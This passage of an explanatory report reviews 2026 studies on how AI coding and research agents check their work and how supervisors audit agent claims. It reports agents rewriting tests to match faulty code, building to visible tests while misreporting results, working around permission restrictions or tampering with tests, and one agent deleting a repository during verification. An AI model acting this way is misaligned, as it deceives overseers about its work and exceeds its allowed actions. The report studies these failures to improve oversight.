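If the agent calculates the expected value for its test in the same way, it also gets 300, and the test passes. In fact, some of the further strain is elastic, meaning that it disappears when the load is removed. If p is the permanent part, the rise in stress has to satisfy both rules:

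50,000 × p = 200,000 × (0.001 − p)

This gives p = 0.0008, a rise of 40 MPa and a stress of 290 MPa. More tests based on the misreading would also pass, whatever strain they used, but a test based on the parameter's definition would catch the error. At 300 MPa, the stress has risen by 50 MPa, which accounts for 50/200,000 = 0.00025 of elastic strain and leaves 0.00075 of permanent strain. That much permanent strain should raise the stress by only 37.5 MPa.

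A correct test doesn't help if the agent then changes it to match a faulty program. On a related task, Kimi K3 first wrote a test with the right expected stress. When its program gave a different value, it replaced the expected stress with a calculation that matched the program. The new tests passed, but the unchanged program failed three of the five independent checks.

Hamdi and colleagues also had one model write the program and another test it. The tester wrote its tests from the task description and could run the program but not read its code. The program could not be submitted until the tester approved it. With GPT-6 Astra writing and Claude Fable 5.1 testing, the estimated chance of succeeding three times in a row was 88.8 percent, compared with 68.8 percent for Astra alone and 79.4 percent for Fable alone.

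This comparison overstates the benefit of a separate tester, because the models working alone had to answer in a single response without running any code. The tester approved 6 wrong programs out of 85, and 10 out of 85 when the two models swapped roles. A tester that misreads the task description the same way the writer did will not catch the resulting error.

**An agent can also pass a test that looks sound without doing what the user asked.** One of the Django bugs in Gao's study affected the flush command, which should immediately send on any text a program is holding in memory but had no effect. The project's official test wrote some text, called flush, wrote more text and then checked whether a flush had happened at any point.

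A small Qwen model changed the write command so that every write also caused a flush. The official test passed, although calling flush directly still did nothing. Gao showed this with a stricter test that cleared the record of flushes after the first write and then called flush, and it failed. The change also caused a crash with outputs that accept text but have no flush command, which had worked before. Another model's correct repair got the same result on the official test, so the official test could not tell the two repairs apart.

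In *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), the gap between what the tests covered and what the user wanted was much larger. Two agents had to rebuild an interactive data table as a library, a package of code that other programs can reuse. In 12 of the 18 attempts, the agent could run 222 tests while working and see which passed, but it could not read the tests' code. The tests had to run on a demonstration page because a table's behavior is visible only when the table is displayed.

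In 11 of those 12 attempts, the agent used the tests and finished with a score of 221 or 222. But in 7 of the 11, it had put at least one tested feature directly into the demonstration page, and the corresponding part of the library was unused or missing. One GPT-5.5 agent reported that it had built the library and that 222 tests had passed, but it had delivered a single 1,758-line file with no library. Ma and colleagues confirmed the problem by disabling parts of the libraries. When they disabled the unused column-resizing code in one attempt, all 29 resizing tests still passed. In an attempt where the page used the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 fail.

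The agents without access to the 222 tests built real libraries, but these passed only 148 to 189 of the tests. The agents had written their own tests, which did not cover the interactive behavior. One agent considered testing the table in a browser but decided its existing tests were enough.

Gao also tested how well models interpret records of test results. Each response had to report the facts correctly, give a verdict, and claim no more than the tests covered. Of 128 planned responses, 122 contained a usable verdict, all of them correct. But 16 responses misreported a fact and another 11 had the facts right but claimed too much, so only 95 of the 128 met the full standard. A correct verdict is therefore weak evidence that the accompanying explanation is accurate. In an earlier test, Qwen3 reported the facts correctly but wrongly declined to give a verdict in 8 of 50 responses.

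### Clear evidence that an agent does not act on

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do when their checks show that they can't continue without help. Its benchmark, ImpasseBench, consists of 102 bugs that an agent can normally repair, with obstacles added. In one version, the agent doesn't have permission to edit the file containing the bug. Eight models worked on the bugs, with up to 80 steps per attempt.

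The researchers defined in advance what counts as sufficient evidence for each obstacle. For the protected file, the system must have refused an edit, and the agent must have either seen that the file belongs to an administrator or tried and failed to change its permissions. This standard avoids penalizing an agent for investigating an error that might go away.

Six of the 12 obstacles were meant to require outside help. On these, the agents gathered sufficient evidence in 98.6 percent of attempts, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made an average of 39 more tool calls, and in 33.5 percent of attempts they continued until they reached the limit. Some tried to get around the restrictions or interfere with the tests, and in every case the researchers detected, the agent already had sufficient evidence.

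One of the six obstacles, a missing software package, doesn't always require help. In a later experiment, Qwen3-Coder-30B repaired at least 46 of 100 bugs with a package missing and never asked for help. That obstacle accounts for only about 6 percent of the attempts in the main experiment, so it hardly affects the overall result. With the other five obstacles, the model repaired nothing until a script removed the obstacle.

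### The "verified" flag

When an agent ended an attempt, it could set a flag called "verified" to false and explain why it had been unable to test its work. Agents did so in 51.1 percent of attempts with one of the six obstacles. In about 15 percent, they ended the attempt without setting the flag to false.

A "verified" flag set to true isn't necessarily wrong, since an agent can sometimes find another way to test its repair. Across the benchmark, the agents set the flag to true 5,674 times. The researchers found support for 37 of these claims and evidence against 17, and left the other 5,620 unresolved. The share of false claims could therefore be anywhere from 0.3 to 99 percent.

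### Giving agents a way to ask for help

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with an extra tool that ends the attempt and sends a person a request for help. They also told the agents when to use it. These are the percentages for attempts with one of the six obstacles:

| | Continued until stopped, without the tool | Continued until stopped, with the tool | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
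| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 25.8 | 68.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1 | 13.8 | 82.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8 | 12.2 | 82.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5 | 0.5 | 93.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.6 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.8 |

Overall, the share of attempts that continued until stopped fell from 33.5 to 6.6 percent. The agents also tried to get around restrictions much less often. They gathered evidence about as quickly as before, so the change was in what they did with it. Because the tool came with instructions, the experiment can't show how much of the effect was due to the tool and how much to the instructions.

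The tool also led to some unnecessary requests for help. In 10 of the 816 attempts where the fault would have cleared after two failed calls, agents asked for help and submitted no repair. Nine of the ten were by GPT-5.6 Terra.

The agents may not have recognized that they were stuck, even though the evidence was in the output they had received, because a model may not have connected one error message with another. Qwen3-Coder-30B seems to have had this difficulty. In the later experiment, the surrounding software checked for the relevant pattern of errors and reminded the model of what it had seen. Requests for help rose from 16.3 to 42.5 percent of attempts. After a request, a script removed the obstacle so the model could continue, and the share of bugs it repaired rose from 7.6 to 21.8 percent. The reminder included a partly completed request form, which may have contributed to the increase.

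The requests described the obstacle better than they described the agent's own work. GPT-5.6 Terra rated 3,149 of them without being told which model had written each one. It judged that 99.7 percent fully described the obstacle, but 35.7 percent left out some of what the agent had changed, what it had tested, or what remained to be done.

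## Why does this judgment matter for human oversight?

Agents can produce claims much faster than people can check them, so a supervisor has to choose which ones to check. That choice depends partly on what each claim is based on. If an agent reports that a new program is faster because it timed both versions, the supervisor can look up the timings. If the agent only read the code and concluded it should be faster, the supervisor has to judge the argument or time both versions. A two-line proof can be more reliable than a noisy measurement, so the argument isn't always the weaker basis. But the two claims need different checks, and they can look identical in a report.

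AI companies already delegate a lot of research to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), estimates how often the company's agents finish delegated tasks without anyone stepping in. From March to October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers may have changed what they delegated, so the increase doesn't show how much the agents improved. The rate also varied by type of task, from 79 percent for watching training runs for problems to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

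The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that each researcher's agents ran for an average of about 46 combined hours per day, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays, which is more than anyone could follow in a working day. At Anthropic, Claude led 26 percent of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, though this estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

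Scientists in other fields face the same shift. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026) describes researchers using agents to modernize scientific software. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* reports that much of their work moved from writing code to verifying results.

### Spending a limited review budget

Suppose agents produce 1,000 claims, 200 of them wrong, and a supervisor has time to check only the 200 that the agents rate least reliable. If the ratings contain no information, about one in five of those claims is wrong, so the supervisor finds about 40 errors and misses 160. If 60 percent of those claims are wrong, the supervisor finds 120 errors and misses 80 with the same amount of work.

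The better rating flags 60 percent of the wrong claims and 10 percent of the right ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. When Kaddour and colleagues had coding models judge finished repairs, the AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.58. A rating that weak would flag between 43 and 66 of the 200 errors. A rating with an AUROC of 0.83, the figure for the experts' feasibility ratings in SciPredict, would flag about 146.

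One proposal, to send work with low ratings to people and accept the rest automatically, can miss many failures. In ordinary reviews, the coding models gave 72 percent of the failed repairs at least a 70 percent chance of being correct, so a team that accepted everything rated 70 percent or higher would have accepted those failures. Telling the models to look for bugs first reduced the share to 45 percent but raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

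### The cost of each kind of error

When an agent skips a needed check, later work may depend on a confident claim that nobody has tested. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results in October 2026. It then withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that relied on it.

A needless check can damage the work as well as waste resources. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a task in which agents had to set up a code repository that publishes web pages. One model checked the pages and passed the task. When the researchers added an instruction to verify its work, it deleted the repository to prepare for another test, lost the script that publishes the pages, and failed. Another model published test content during a last-minute check and never removed it.

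### Can experiments settle questions about AI safety?

Checking is especially hard in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that nobody can directly test some of the field's central questions. For example, developers can't safely give a powerful new model the chance to cause serious harm to see how it behaves. They have to measure something else, such as its honesty on test questions, and judge what the result implies.

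An agent doing this research might answer a measurable question instead of the one it was asked. Suppose a developer asks whether a model will be honest about work that nobody can check, and the agent reports that the model scored 97 percent on an honesty test. Even if the agent ran the test properly, the test could only include answers someone could check, so the developer still needs an argument that the result applies to work nobody can check.

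Bowkis and colleagues think people are often poor judges of such arguments. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. Experiments and new theories eventually corrected that mistake, as they do in most sciences. In alignment research, the correction might come only after a developer has released an unsafe model.

Combining many results can make this worse if they share an assumption. Suppose ten studies each have a 30 percent chance of missing a serious fault in a model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million (0.3 to the power 10). But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5 percent chance of being false, and every study would miss the fault if it is false. Then the chance that all ten miss the fault is at least 5 percent, and adding studies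 that rely on the same assumption would not reduce it below that.

Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful about starting with experiments. He is most optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods, such as mathematical proof. He thinks agents could do a huge amount of this work, which would then help people safely automate the rest, which he calls conceptual alignment research. He thinks this has a real chance of succeeding but could also plausibly fail.

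Some evidence supports the first part of this plan. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports progress on ten known failures, measured with public benchmarks or automated auditing tools. According to the paper, the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

A bolder view is that training on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will also give models good judgment on tasks that people can't check. Bowkis and colleagues attribute this view to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, citing an interview. One argument for it is that models write well even though writing has no answer key. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can recognize good writing and so can train models on it directly, but can't recognize good answers to the hardest questions in alignment.

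A comment on Carlsmith's essay points out that even ordinary measurements can depend on conceptual work. The commenter had found very different figures for how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, and attributed the difference to a false, unstated assumption behind one of the measurements. Someone who trusted only data might instead conclude that the answer depends on the method in some complicated way. The incomplete simulators in *SciResearch-Eval* caused the same kind of error as the unstated assumption.

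Both sides accept that agents can do some measurable research, but they disagree about whether that success will carry over to judging what the measurements mean. So far there is little evidence that it does. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* calls the poor performance of leading agents on open-ended AI research an unresolved bottleneck. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing models on projects that finished after the models' training data ends, because people then know the outcomes but the models don't.

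### Poor judgment and the reward for looking finished

An agent may present untested work as finished because it can't tell that the work needs a test. Or it may be able to tell, but have learned that finished-looking work earns a reward. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, describe how the second case can arise in programming. If an agent works until its tests pass, passing the tests becomes the goal. Many faulty programs can pass a small set of tests, and the agent has no incentive to prefer a correct one.

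Human approval can create the same incentive. Suppose a reviewer gives 1 point for a report that claims complete success and 0.2 points for one that admits a gap, and catches 30 percent of false claims. If a caught claim earns nothing, a false claim of success earns 0.7 points on average, compared with 0.2 for admitting the gap. For the honest report to score higher on average, the reviewer would have to deduct more than 1.67 points for each false claim caught, or catch more of them.

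Developers' own evaluations suggest the problem is real. Bowkis and colleagues cite results on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. Poor judgment could explain a false report more easily than an attempt to cheat.

Changing the incentives while keeping the evidence the same can help distinguish the two causes. When agents in ImpasseBench had a way to ask for help and instructions for using it, far fewer kept working on tasks they couldn't finish, so many of them could evidently recognize the obstacle. In SciPredict, the models had no obvious incentive to give high feasibility ratings, yet their ratings barely separated right predictions from wrong ones, which looks more like poor judgment.

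The cause of an error matters because better incentives can help a model that already recognizes what it hasn't tested. If a model doesn't recognize this, penalizing its errors won't give it the information it lacks, and may just teach it to call everything uncertain. That model needs better training in judgment or an outside check.

### Records, independent checks and labels

Execution records let a supervisor see whether a check took place. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that carry out research and found that 83 percent had released their code, but only 38 percent had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Code shows only what an agent could have run, while a full trace shows what it ran and can reveal whether a reported result was the best of many attempts.

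Records are most useful for catching false claims about what an agent did, because a program can compare the agent's report with its command log. They don't show whether a test could have exposed an error. They are also too long for anyone to read in full when each researcher's agents run for dozens of hours a day. The survey measured how often records are available, not whether they help reviewers catch more mistakes.

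Independent verification can find errors that the agent's own tests miss. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways to organize checking, using seven coding models and about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks. The best-performing approach used a separate and usually cheaper model, called the critic, which ran its own tests and reported any problems for the agent to fix. The table shows the range of average gains in percentage points and the cost relative to no added checking.

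| Type of checking | Gain, Terminal-Bench | Gain, SWE-bench | Cost, Terminal-Bench | Cost, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent at the start to check its work | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 1.03 to 1.08 | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| Remind it while it works | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.90 to 1.12 | 0.85 to 0.89 |
| Reject its finished work and make it continue | 2.1 to 6.0 | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.60 to 1.76 | 1.48 to 1.56 |
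| Use a separate critic | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.13 to 1.25 | 1.00 to 1.04 |

In one task, an agent had to find dates in log entries and assumed that the date always came after the network address. Its own tests relied on the same assumption. The critic tried an entry with the date first, which exposed the error.

Sion and April tested whether the verifier needs to be a different model. They planted 46 faults in three small programs. Tests by the agent that had built each program caught 85.1 percent of them on average, and tests by the same model starting afresh caught 95.4 percent. Tests by a model from another company also caught 85.1 percent. The fresh start seems to have helped, but the other company's model may just have been worse at testing, so the result is weak evidence on whether using a different company's model helps.

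Agreement between models from different companies can also be misleading. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the three models predicted whether each repair would succeed before it began. They agreed in 87 percent of cases, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were correct.

An independent verifier can also reject good work. Every program the builder finished in Sion and April's study was correct, but the strongest set of independent tests blocked 14 of 15. Most of those blocks came from a fault in the software that ran the tests. With that fault fixed, the tests would still have blocked 8. A supervisor would have to sort out such false alarms. The study couldn't measure how often a verifier would stop a faulty program.

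With separate labels, the supervisor could see what kind of support each claim has. Sion and April propose a report that marks each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified, with the evidence attached. Their example report includes a sequence of steps that charges a customer twice and a note that nobody has tested simultaneous payments across several servers. They did not produce such reports in their experiment or test whether the reports help people make better decisions.

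Labeling claims as "tested" or "inferred" could help reviewers find more errors with the same number of checks, even if the agents can't rate their own reliability. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 claims are labeled "tested" and 30 of them are wrong, while 170 of the 400 "inferred" claims are wrong. Checking 200 inferred claims at random would find about 85 errors, compared with about 40 if the 200 were drawn from all the claims. This gain depends on inferred claims being wrong more often than tested ones, which will vary with the work. The labels should also come from the execution record where possible, because an agent that benefits from appearing to have finished its work has a reason to label everything "tested".

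A label has to apply to the exact claim. In the honesty example, "the model scored 97 percent on this test" is a tested claim, but "the model will be honest about work that nobody can check" is inferred, and would still be inferred if the agent ran the same test a hundred times.
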